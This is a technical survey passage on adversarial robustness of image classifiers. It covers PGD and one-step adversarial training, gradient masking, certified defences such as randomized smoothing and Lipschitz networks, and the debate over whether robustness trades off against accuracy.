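The case for PGD rests on evidence that it reaches similar losses from different starting points. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on each of five pictures from each dataset, and the final losses were similar, with no outliers. The end points were about as far apart as random points in the ball, and the directions to them from the original picture were nearly at right angles. Along the straight line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point. The ball around a picture thus seems to contain many changes that are almost equally bad, and PGD reaches one of them from nearly any start.

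On this evidence, they proposed resistance to gradient attacks as a security standard. They compared it to modern cryptography, where a system need only be secure against an attacker with limited computing power.

Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that the restarts can't rule out a rare, isolated point with a much higher loss. Mosbach and colleagues found that networks trained with the logit pairing defences behave less regularly, so anyone who changes the training method has to repeat the experiment.

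### Why one-step training failed

Training on FGSM examples uses a cruder inner attack for the same objective and takes much less computation. Mądry and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10 with perturbations limited to 8/255, using a standard residual network and a version with layers ten times as wide. The table gives test accuracy.

| Network | Training pictures | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
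|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | ordinary | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Standard | FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| Standard | PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| Wide | ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Wide | FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Wide | PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The networks trained on FGSM examples are more accurate on attacked pictures than on clean ones, which should be impossible for a real attack, and PGD fools them every time. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, had already seen this higher accuracy on attacked pictures with ImageNet, where their FGSM-trained Inception v3 scored 76.6% on clean pictures and 88.7% on FGSM pictures at 8/255. They named the effect label leaking, because FGSM uses the correct label to compute a change so simple and predictable that a network can learn to read the label from it.

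To prevent label leaking, Kurakin and colleagues switched to a one-step attack that targets the class the network rates least likely and does not use the correct label. They replaced half of each training batch with these examples and varied $\epsilon$ at random, because networks trained at one fixed $\epsilon$ became robust only to that value. At $\epsilon = 16/255$, this training raised accuracy against the one-step attack from 29.5% to 73.9%, while clean accuracy fell only from 78.4% to 77.6%. But an iterative version of the same attack reduced the trained network's accuracy to 1.5%, compared with 0.7% for an undefended network. Training on iterative examples lowered clean accuracy without improving robustness, and Kurakin and colleagues suggested that the task might need much larger networks.

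Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) explained the failure in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*. A network can have a low loss on one-step examples because it is robust, or because its loss curves so sharply near each image that a single gradient step fails to find a strong adversarial example. The weights determine both the network's answers and the attack's direction, so training can lower the loss by weakening the attack.

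Their measurements on the ImageNet network from Kurakin and colleagues fit this account. The one-step and iterative changes had a cosine similarity of 0.13 on an ordinary Inception v3 and only 0.02 on the adversarially trained one (1 would mean the same direction). The trained network's gradients were larger than the ordinary network's, so its loss surface was not simply flat. One-step examples made on the trained network were also weak against other networks. The ordinary Inception v3 misclassified 36.4% of them, compared with 69.6% of the examples made on itself. The trained network misclassified 26.6% of its own one-step examples and 36.3% of those made on a different network, Inception v4. The black-box attack thus beat the white-box one, which is a sign of gradient masking. This masking was not designed but arose from the training itself.

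Tramèr and colleagues added adversarial examples made on other, fixed networks, because training cannot distort those networks' gradients. A network trained this way won the first round of a 2017 competition in which entrants attacked one another's defences without access to them. Mądry and colleagues object that the method gives no protection against white-box PGD. One-step training may still be salvageable. In *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training*, Vivek and Babu (2020) added penalties to the loss that discourage gradient masking, and their networks performed about as well as those trained on multi-step attacks.

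### The case for larger networks

Mądry and colleagues give a geometric argument for larger networks. A straight line may separate two groups of points in a plane but still cut through some of the squares drawn around those points to represent their $L_\infty$ balls. A boundary that avoids all the squares has to bend around their corners, so it needs a network that can represent a more complicated function.

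*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* tested the effect of network size on MNIST, starting with a tiny network that had two filters in its first layer and four in its second, and repeatedly doubling its size. Even small networks classified well when trained on ordinary digits, but they gave every image the same label when trained on PGD examples with $\epsilon = 0.3$. Larger networks learned from the PGD examples, and the adversarial loss that training could reach fell as the networks grew.

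Larger networks help less on CIFAR-10 than this suggests. Making the PGD-trained network ten times wider raised its clean accuracy from 79.4% to 87.3%, but raised its accuracy under 20-step PGD only from 43.7% to 45.8%. This supports the claim that robust training needs larger networks, but gives little reason to think larger networks would be enough. Mądry and colleagues called their CIFAR-10 robustness "still far from satisfactory" and expected it to improve with size.

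Kurakin and colleagues had found a similar pattern on ImageNet. Adding two blocks of layers cut the loss of clean accuracy from 0.8 points to 0.6. In networks with twice the usual number of filters, accuracy on one-step examples came close to clean accuracy, but none of their networks came close on iterative examples. Later groups scaled up PGD training much further, and both clean and adversarial accuracy rose, but a gap remained.

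### What the 2017 networks achieved

An ordinarily trained MNIST network of the size that Mądry and colleagues used scored 99.2% on clean digits and 6.4% under FGSM with $\epsilon = 0.3$. The PGD-trained version scored 98.8% on clean digits, 93.2% under one run of 40-step PGD, the attack it had trained on, and 89.3% under the strongest attack they tried, which used 100 steps and 20 restarts. On MNIST, then, PGD training made the network much more robust and lowered its clean accuracy by only 0.4 points.

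On CIFAR-10, worst-case training lowered clean accuracy by 7.9 points, from 95.2% to 87.3%, and the network still misclassified more than half of the images under the strongest attack tested. It did much better against adversarial examples transferred from other networks. Its accuracy was 86.0% on PGD examples made on an ordinarily trained copy, just below its clean accuracy, and 64.2% on those made on an independent PGD-trained copy.

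MNIST may be an easy case. Mądry and colleagues found that their robust MNIST network used only three of the 32 filters in its first layer, each with a single non-zero weight. Such a filter sets every pixel below a certain brightness to zero, so slightly brightening a dark pixel has no effect. Tramèr and colleagues point out that rounding each pixel to pure black or white gives MNIST networks similar robustness without any adversarial training. No such rule is known for photographs, which are not black and white. Thresholding is less simple than it looks, though, because when Mądry and colleagues tried to build the features they had found into a network by hand, PGD fooled it on every test picture.

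### Proofs in place of attacks

A figure such as 45.8% holds only until someone finds a better attack. Several groups therefore kept the min-max objective but replaced the inner attack with a mathematical bound. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) argues that an attack always underestimates the worst loss, and that minimising an underestimate pushes training towards networks for which the estimate is badly wrong. This happens in one-step training. A bound that overestimates the worst loss instead pushes training away from networks for which the bound is loose, because their loss looks too high. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on certified networks, makes the same criticism of adversarial training.

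Such a bound yields a certificate, a proof that no change within the ball alters the prediction. A certified prediction can still be wrong, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network labels correctly and with a certificate. True robust accuracy is at least the certified accuracy and at most the accuracy under attack.

For a linear classifier the bound is exact, since the worst change shifts the score by $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. In a deeper network the gradient takes the place of the weights, but it varies from point to point. Raghunathan and colleagues use its largest value in the ball. Let $f$ be the score of a wrong class minus the score of the correct one, so that an attack succeeds if $f$ becomes positive. Then for any $\tilde{x}$ in the ball $B_\epsilon(x)$,

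$$f(\tilde{x}) \le f(x) + \epsilon \max_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x)} \|\nabla f(x')\|_1 .$$

Finding this maximum is too hard. With one hidden layer, though, the gradient depends on the picture only through the slopes of the hidden units, which lie between 0 and 1. Raghunathan and colleagues let these slopes take any values in that range, whether or not a real picture produces them. The problem then resembles MAXCUT, a hard problem about dividing networks of points, which has a good approximation called a semidefinite relaxation. The relaxed maximum depends only on the weights, so one calculation applies to every picture. On MNIST with $\epsilon = 0.1$, their network had 4.2% error on clean digits, and they proved that no attack could raise the error above 35%.

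Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, handled networks with several layers. Suppose that the input $\hat{z}$ to a ReLU unit stays between $\ell$ and $u$ for every picture in the ball. If $\ell$ and $u$ have the same sign, the unit behaves like a straight line and needs no approximation. If zero lies between them, Wong and Kolter let the output $z$ take any value in a triangle:

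$$z \ge 0, \qquad z \ge \hat{z}, \qquad z \le \frac{u(\hat{z}-\ell)}{u-\ell}.$$

With $\ell = -1$ and $u = 1$, for instance, an input of 0 gives an output of 0, but the triangle allows anything up to 0.5. This slack makes the bound pessimistic, but the triangle keeps all the constraints linear, so finding the worst outcome becomes a linear program. Solving one for every picture and class would take far too long, but any valid solution of a companion problem, the dual, also gives a correct bound. A single backward pass through a slightly modified network produces such a solution, and training can then lower the bound directly.

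On MNIST with $\epsilon = 0.1$, Wong and Kolter's certified network had a clean error of 1.80%, compared with 1.07% for an ordinary network. PGD raised the certified network's error to 4.11%, and the proof showed that it could not exceed 5.82%, so the worst-case error lies between those two figures. Clean error increased more on harder data. It rose from 9.36% to 21.73% on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothes, and from 16.01% to 20.38% on photographs of house numbers, although the proof there covered changes of only 0.01 per pixel.

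Computation was the other obstacle. The MNIST network took five hours to train, between a hundred and a thousand times as long as ordinary training. Computing the bounds requires a separate pass for every number in the input, which Wong and Kolter considered infeasible for ImageNet. *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (Wong, Metzen and colleagues, 2018) presented a faster version that reduced the certified error from 5.8% to 3.1% on MNIST, and from 80% to 36.4% on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 2/255, a quarter of the usual limit.

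These bounds were also loose on any network not trained against them. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) introduced a tighter bound that gave useful guarantees for three networks trained in other ways. Much of the later work on $L_\infty$ certificates uses interval bound propagation, a simpler method that tracks the lowest and highest possible values of every unit from layer to layer. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) compares four such methods on CIFAR-10 and uses accuracy under attack as an upper limit on the accuracy a more exact proof could certify.

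### Randomized smoothing

By early 2019 only one kind of certificate worked on full-size ImageNet pictures, and it treats the network as a black box. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any base classifier $f$ and build a smoothed classifier $g$ from it. To classify a picture, $g$ adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of it, runs $f$ on each copy and returns the most frequent answer:

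$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\ \mathbb{P}\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Suppose that $f$ returns the most likely class with probability $p_A$ and the runner-up with probability $p_B$. Cohen and colleagues proved that $g$ gives the same answer for every picture within the $L_2$ distance

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value below which a share $p$ of a standard normal distribution lies. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.99$ and $p_B = 0.01$, the two inverse values are 2.33 and −2.33, and the radius is about 1.16. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, it shrinks to 0.64. For scale, a radius of 1.0 lets an attacker turn one colour value from black to full brightness, or change a thousand values by 8/255 each.

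The proof is easiest to follow with two classes. Changing the picture by $\delta$ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$, and for a small $\delta$ the new cloud largely overlaps the old one. The worst possible base classifier would put all its errors where the new cloud is densest relative to the old, which is the region beyond a flat boundary at right angles to $\delta$. Even then, the probability of the original class only falls to

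$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big).$$

In the example with $p_A = 0.99$, a change of length 1.0 lowers $p_A$ to 0.63, and a change of length 1.16 lowers it to one half. The argument assumes nothing about $f$, so it works for networks of any size. It is also tight, meaning that nobody can prove a larger radius from $p_A$ and $p_B$ alone. Two earlier groups had proved smaller radii for the same method. *Position* (2025) still ranks this kind of derivation as the best-performing.

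In practice nobody can compute $p_A$ exactly. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies to guess the top class and 100,000 more to estimate a lower bound on its probability, then set $p_B$ to one minus that bound. The chance that the resulting radius is wrong is at most 0.1%. Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds on a graphics card, while predicting from 100 copies without a certificate took 0.15 seconds. Even if every copy gets the same label, 100,000 copies can't certify a radius beyond about $4\sigma$, so larger radii require more noise.

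The noise also lowers clean accuracy, because the base classifier has to recognise pictures through it. More noise gives larger certificates but hides more of the picture. On ImageNet, the smoothed network that did best at radius 0.5 had 67% clean accuracy, and the one that did best at radius 3.0 had 44%. An ordinary Inception v3 had reached 78.4% in experiments by Kurakin and colleagues.

### Certified accuracy by 2026

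Smoothing has become faster. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) approximates the network as linear around each picture to calculate the effect of the noise analytically, and reports higher certified accuracy at nearly ten times the speed.

The main alternative for $L_2$ changes is a network whose sensitivity has a known limit. A function is $L$-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than $L$ times the change in its input. Brau and colleagues explain that if the top class leads the runner-up by a margin $M$, no input change shorter than $M/(L\sqrt{2})$ can alter the label. Computing this guarantee takes one ordinary run of the network, with no chance of error. The formula guarantees almost nothing for an ordinary network, because the easy estimate of $L$ is the product of all the layers' limits, which is about 600 million for fifty layers with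 a limit of 1.5 each. Designers instead constrain every layer to a limit of 1, usually with orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without stretching it, and then train for large margins.

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) report the best results of this kind in *LipNeXt*. On CIFAR-10, their network, trained with extra images from an image generator, has 92.7% clean accuracy and 81.7% certified accuracy at radius 36/255. The 2021 network in their comparison, trained without the extra images, had 74.6% clean accuracy and 61.4% certified accuracy at the same radius. The new network's certified accuracy drops to 55.8% at radius 108/255. The table lists their ImageNet results alongside the smoothing results of 2019.

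| Method | $L_2$ radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, Cohen and colleagues | 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| Smoothing, Cohen and colleagues | 1.0 | 57% | 37% |
| Smoothing, Cohen and colleagues | 2.0 | 57% | 19% |
| Smoothing, Cohen and colleagues | 3.0 | 44% | 12% |
| Lipschitz network, Hu and colleagues | 0.14 (36/255) | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| Lipschitz network, Hu and colleagues | 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

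At radius 1.0, a Lipschitz network with two billion weights still does worse on both measures than the smoothed network of 2019. It trades that performance for a certificate that is certain and takes almost no computation. Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for each radius, and the one for the larger radius lost 16 points of clean accuracy.

Their experiments give some support to the old hope that larger networks would help. On a 400-class part of ImageNet, making the layers four times as wide raised clean accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 22.9% to 30.0%. On CIFAR-10 without the generated images, quadrupling the number of weights raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy at radius 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%, so larger networks also needed more data. Designers cannot simply switch to the transformer, the architecture behind most large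 models, because its central operation, attention, has no finite Lipschitz constant. In October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer with certificates comparable to those of convolutional networks.

These $L_2$ radii are also small compared with the changes that $L_\infty$ attacks allow. A change of length 36/255, spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 picture, alters each by only about 0.65/255, while PGD at the usual limit can alter each by 8/255.

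## The view that accuracy depends on patterns an attacker can change

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) argues that some loss of clean accuracy may be unavoidable, however large the network and however much data it learns from. On this account, an ordinary classifier gets part of its accuracy from patterns that help to predict the label but that a small change can reverse. A robust classifier has to ignore these patterns, so it loses the accuracy they bring. The alternative is that a much larger network might lose nothing, since PGD training on CIFAR-10 lowered clean accuracy less in a wider network. Mądry co-wrote the paper, so its more pessimistic view came partly from the group that had been most hopeful about worst-case training.

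### A task where accuracy and robustness conflict

Tsipras and colleagues prove their claim for an artificial task with two classes. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the input consists of $d+1$ numbers, called features:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad x_2,\dots,x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y,\, 1).$$

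The first feature matches the label with probability $p$, say 0.95, and an attacker who can move each feature by less than 1 can't change its sign. The other $d$ features are nearly pure noise. Their average value is a small number $\eta$ for one class and $-\eta$ for the other.

When $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, a single weak feature has the same sign as the label only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has a mean of $0.03y$ and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.87% of the time. The first feature matches the label only 95% of the time, so a classifier trained for clean accuracy will rely mostly on the average.

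Suppose an attacker can move each feature by $\epsilon = 2\eta = 0.06$, which is small compared with the noise's standard deviation of 1. Subtracting $0.06y$ from every weak feature shifts the mean of their average from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$, and the averaging classifier's accuracy falls to 0.13%.

Other classifiers can do better than this, but only by giving up clean accuracy. The theorem covers every possible classifier for the task. If its clean accuracy is at least $1-\delta$, then its robust accuracy is at most

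$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta \qquad \text{whenever } \epsilon \ge 2\eta.$$

The proof uses only the attack just described. Let $a$ be the classifier's error rate on clean inputs whose first feature is right, and $b$ its error rate on clean inputs whose first feature is wrong. The clean error is then $pa + (1-p)b$, which is at most $\delta$. After the attacker subtracts $2\eta y$ from the weak features, their distribution is exactly that of the opposite class. An attacked input with a right first feature therefore looks just like a clean input of the opposite class with a wrong first feature. The classifier labels the attacked input correctly only if it would have got that clean input wrong, which happens at rate $b$. By the same argument, it is correct at rate $a$ on attacked inputs with a wrong first feature. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most

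$$pb + (1-p)a \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\big(pa + (1-p)b\big) \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta,$$

where the first inequality holds because $p$ is at least one half.

With $p = 0.95$, the factor is 19. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy the bound is also 95%, and a classifier that uses only the first feature reaches it. More training data would not raise these limits, since they come from the distribution.

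Tsipras and colleagues also show that, for a linear support vector machine, ordinary training gives more than 99% clean accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy when $\eta$ is at least $4/\sqrt{d}$ and $p$ is at most 0.975. Under the same conditions, adversarial training gives zero weight to all the weak features, which makes clean and robust accuracy both equal to $p$. The weak features could also explain why attacks transfer between classifiers, since every ordinary classifier for this task relies on the same ones and is therefore vulnerable to the same attack.

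Photographs may not resemble this task. The theorem assumes that $p$ is below 1, so that no classifier can be both accurate and robust. If the first feature always matched the label, a classifier could use it alone without losing accuracy. People seem to be a counterexample, because they recognise most photographs and small changes don't mislead them. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score lower than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use brittle patterns that people ignore. They add that even if a perfect classifier exists for some benchmark, the accuracy of current networks may still depend on brittle patterns and would fall under robust training. The second reply is easier to defend, but it weakens their argument considerably, because a better method might then find the perfect classifier.

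### Adversarial training with few and many images

Some researchers had hoped that adversarial training would raise clean accuracy, since it resembles data augmentation, the usual practice of adding altered copies of the training images. Tsipras and colleagues trained networks on subsets of different sizes to find out. With few images, adversarial training did improve clean accuracy, mainly on MNIST. As they added images the benefit shrank, and eventually the adversarially trained networks fell behind the ordinary ones. On the full datasets they obtained these results for $L_\infty$ changes:

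| Dataset | Limit $\epsilon$ in training and testing | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy of an ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | none | 99.31% | – | – |
| MNIST | 0.1 | 99.36% | 95.05% | 29.45% |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 98.99% | 92.86% | 0.05% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 97.37% | 89.92% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | none | 92.20% | – | – |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 89.64% | 69.92% | 0.99% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 86.54% | 57.79% | 0.08% |
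| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 79.57% | 41.93% | 0.00% |

Clean accuracy falls as $\epsilon$ grows, as the theory predicts, because a stronger attacker can reverse more features. Mixing clean images into each training batch does not remove the trade-off. At $\epsilon = 8/255$ on CIFAR-10, it raised clean accuracy from 79.57% to 84.72% but lowered robust accuracy from 41.93% to 37.56%.

These results are consistent with the theory, but a network or dataset too small for the harder task could also produce them. The comparison of dataset sizes does rule out the optimistic view that adversarial training is just a stronger form of data augmentation.

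A linear classifier allows a closer test because its weights show which features it uses. A pixel should help such a classifier against an attacker only if its correlation with the label is at least about $\epsilon$. Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell MNIST 5s from 7s. Ordinary training gave weight even to very weakly correlated pixels, while adversarial training gave none to pixels below a threshold. Ordinary training on only the most strongly correlated pixels produced a more robust classifier than adversarial training had. Including more pixels raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness. This is good evidence that the mechanism operates on real images, though the two digits are easy to tell apart and the model is very simple.

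### What robust networks respond to

If robust networks lose accuracy because they stop using patterns that people can't see, the patterns they still use should look meaningful to people. Tsipras and colleagues tested this by drawing the loss gradient as an image, which highlights the pixels that most influence the loss. The image looks like noise for an ordinary network, but for an adversarially trained one it follows edges and other visible parts of the object, even with no processing beyond scaling and clipping.

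"Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy" also reports PGD attacks with much larger limits than those used in training. On Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet grouped into nine broad animal classes, the attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.25, fifty times the training limit. Against an ordinary network, PGD produced a noisy version of the original photograph. Against a robust network, it often produced an image that a person would take for another class of animal, and blending this image with the original gave a smooth transition between the two animals. These results are also evidence against gradient masking, because following the robust network's gradient often led to a change of class that people could see.

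Tsipras and colleagues argue that because researchers choose the norm ball so that people see the same object everywhere inside it, a network that learns to ignore changes within the ball has to rely on patterns that people also rely on. Their evidence is mostly pictures that readers must judge by eye, and they call their experiments exploratory. The pictures show that robust networks use visible patterns, but they can't show the other half of the argument, that invisible patterns had been helping ordinary networks get labels right.

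### Eighteen ImageNet networks

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, tested for the trade-off in networks that nobody had tried to make robust. They compared 18 well-known ImageNet networks from 2012 to 2017, whose clean accuracy ranged from 41.5% for the smallest MobileNet, a design for phones, to 82.7% for NASNet. For each network, they took up to 1,000 test images that it classified correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label. Smaller changes were enough to fool the more accurate networks. The size of the change fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the error rate, so each halving of the error rate went with about the same reduction in size. The result was similar on the 327 images that all 18 networks classified correctly.

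Su and colleagues concluded that designers had sacrificed robustness for accuracy. Later papers have cited the study as evidence for a general law. One of them, *On the uncertainty principle of neural networks* (2022), proposes that accuracy and robustness limit each other as position and momentum do in physics.

A comparison of this kind can't support such a strong conclusion, because the 18 networks differ in design, depth, size and image resolution as well as in accuracy. Su and colleagues found that a network's family matters more for its robustness than its size does. Within the ResNet, Inception and DenseNet families, the deeper networks were slightly more robust to $L_\infty$ changes and mostly more accurate, which is the opposite of the overall trend. One of the MobileNets was among the easiest networks to fool, although its clean accuracy was only 59.1%.

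All 18 networks are also fragile. For each one, ten steps of an iterative attack were enough to make it assign the attacker's chosen label to most images. The study therefore compares networks that can all be fooled by small perturbations, with only slight differences in the size needed. It shows that years of progress on ImageNet had not also made networks robust. To find out how robustness affects clean accuracy, one has to train a network to be robust and measure how its clean accuracy changes.

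### Robust and non-robust features in photographs

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, supplied the missing half of the argument, that patterns invisible to people do help networks to classify photographs. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. For two classes, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst allowed change:

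$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\, f(x)\big] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\ y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust. In the artificial task, with $p = 0.95$ and $\epsilon = 0.06$, the first feature has a correlation of 0.90 with the label, which an attacker can lower only to 0.84. A weak feature has a correlation of 0.03, which an attacker can lower to $-0.03$.

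In their first experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10. They took an adversarially trained network and treated the values in its last hidden layer as the features it uses. For each training image $x$, they started from a random, unrelated training image, changed it by gradient descent until its values in that layer nearly matched those of $x$, and gave the result the label of $x$. Any pattern the robust network doesn't use should then come from the unrelated image and carry no information about the label. As a control, they built a second dataset the same way from an ordinary network. They then trained new networks on each dataset with ordinary training and tested them on the real test images, with attacks limited by $L_2$ distance.

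| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust, $L_2$ 0.25 | Robust, $L_2$ 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, real images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, real images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, images built from the robust network | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, images built from the ordinary network | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training on the "robust" images, without any attacks during training, produced a fairly robust network. Running PGD for up to 2,500 steps barely changed the result. Ilyas and colleagues infer that fragility depends on the data as well as the training method. The new network was still much less robust than the one that had supplied the features, and researchers came to disagree about why.

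The second experiment did the reverse and left only non-robust features to learn from. Ilyas and colleagues took each training image, chose a wrong class, and used PGD on an ordinary network to make a small change that produced the wrong label. They then gave the image that wrong label in the new training set. To a person, the set looks like a collection of clear photographs with mistaken labels. A new network trained on it nevertheless classified many real, unaltered test images correctly:

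| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, wrong class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, always the next class in the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The strongest evidence is in the last row, where the wrong label is always the next class in the list. A network could do well in training by learning to label pictures of dogs "frog", but it would then mislabel real dogs the same way and get nearly every test image wrong. The trained network labelled 43.7% of test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. It must have learned from the small changes, so those changes contain patterns that also occur in real photographs of the target class.

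The result with random labels has another possible explanation. Gabriel Goh pointed out that a small change can also weakly encode a robust feature, and that a network might learn from that encoding. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues agree in their reply to critics, *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), that this can happen with random labels. When the labels come from the next class, the robust features strongly indicate the original class, and a small change can't reverse that.

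Ilyas and colleagues also used the experiment to explain transfer. They trained five architectures on the next-class images made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that learned most from these images. This suggests that examples transfer between networks that learn the same non-robust features. It also fits the results of Su and colleagues, who tested all 306 pairs of their networks. Most examples transferred only within a family, but those made on the VGG networks fooled all the others. Evidently, an architecture does not necessarily learn every feature present in the data, and Engstrom and colleagues allow for this.

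### Does reliance on such features imply a cost?

A classifier can be robust without losing accuracy even when the data contain non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues describe two-class problems in which ordinary training finds a perfectly accurate but fragile classifier, while adversarial training finds one that is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. In such problems, the robust features alone are enough to classify every example. Robustness lowers accuracy only if they are not enough, as in the task of Tsipras and colleagues when $p$ is below 1.

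A second artificial task shows how adversarial training moves a classifier away from non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues consider two classes with Gaussian distributions, which have means $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The best ordinary classifier divides each component of $\mu$ by the variance in that direction, so it gives large weight to directions in which the data vary little. A small change in such a direction moves the score a long way. They prove that training against a weak enough $L_2$ attacker keeps the mean but replaces each variance $s$ with

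$$\frac{s}{2} + \frac{1}{\lambda} + \sqrt{\frac{s}{\lambda} + \frac{s^2}{4}},$$

where $1/\lambda$ grows with the strength of the attacker. If $1/\lambda$ is 0.1, a variance of 1 becomes 1.19 and a variance of 0.01 becomes 0.137. The classifier hardly changes the weight of the first direction but reduces that of the second almost fourteenfold. It no longer matches the true distribution, so its clean accuracy can fall.

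In the first experiment, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs from 95.25% to 90.83%. These two figures don't show how much of the loss came from dropping useful features and how much from the greater difficulty of robust training.

### Adversarial examples that carry no useful feature

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples have nothing to do with useful features. To attack a network $f$, he trained ten more networks $f_i$ of the same design from different random starting weights. He then looked for a small change that makes $f$ return the target class while the other ten still return the correct one, by minimising

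$$L(f, x, y_{\text{target}}) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x, y).$$

Within the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255, his attack reached its target on 98.6% of images, almost as often as PGD did. But only 0.8% of his examples caused the same error in a newly trained network, compared with 52.1% for PGD. He then repeated the next-class experiment. A network trained on ordinary PGD examples classified 23.7% of real test images correctly, compared with 2.5% for a network trained on his examples. The second network had learned the visible patterns, and it labeled 75.9% of test images as the next class.

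He also built a dataset with no non-robust features. Each image is all black (pixel value $-1$) or all white ($+1$), with slight noise in each pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. When a ResNet18 was trained until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 per pixel altered its prediction on almost every test image. The network had still been robust after one pass through the data. Here the fragility came entirely from overfitting to the wrong labels.

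Engstrom and colleagues accept these results. They say they never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features, only that enough do for the problem to remain after every bug is fixed. They also point out that Nakkiran's examples don't transfer between models, and that models trained on them don't learn to classify ordinary images, which supports their view that transfer comes from shared features. The two sides don't really disagree on this point, but Nakkiran also objects to the formal definition of non-robust features. He considers it empty because for any robust feature one can construct a non-robust one that agrees with it on all natural images. Ilyas and colleagues admit that their definition is too loose and rely on the experiments instead.

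No one knew how common each kind was until Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) proposed a way to measure this in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. They train four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights and compare the copies' average output on the original image and on the altered one. They divide the difference by the typical difference between clean images of the two classes. A score near 1 means the copies' output also shifts to the new class, so the attack has altered a feature that the networks share. A score near 0 means the attack exploits a quirk of one network, which they call an adversarial bug.

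For an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, 64.3% of successful PGD examples scored below 0.10 when the limit was 1/255. The share fell to 39.6% at 3/255 and to 0.2% at 8/255. For an adversarially trained network, the share was still 36.6% at 8/255 and fell to 3.5% only at 32/255. Bugs thus seem to need smaller changes than features, and PGD seems to use mostly features once the limit is large enough. These shares cover only the examples PGD finds, though, and Nakkiran's attack shows that a deliberate search can find many bugs at 8/255.

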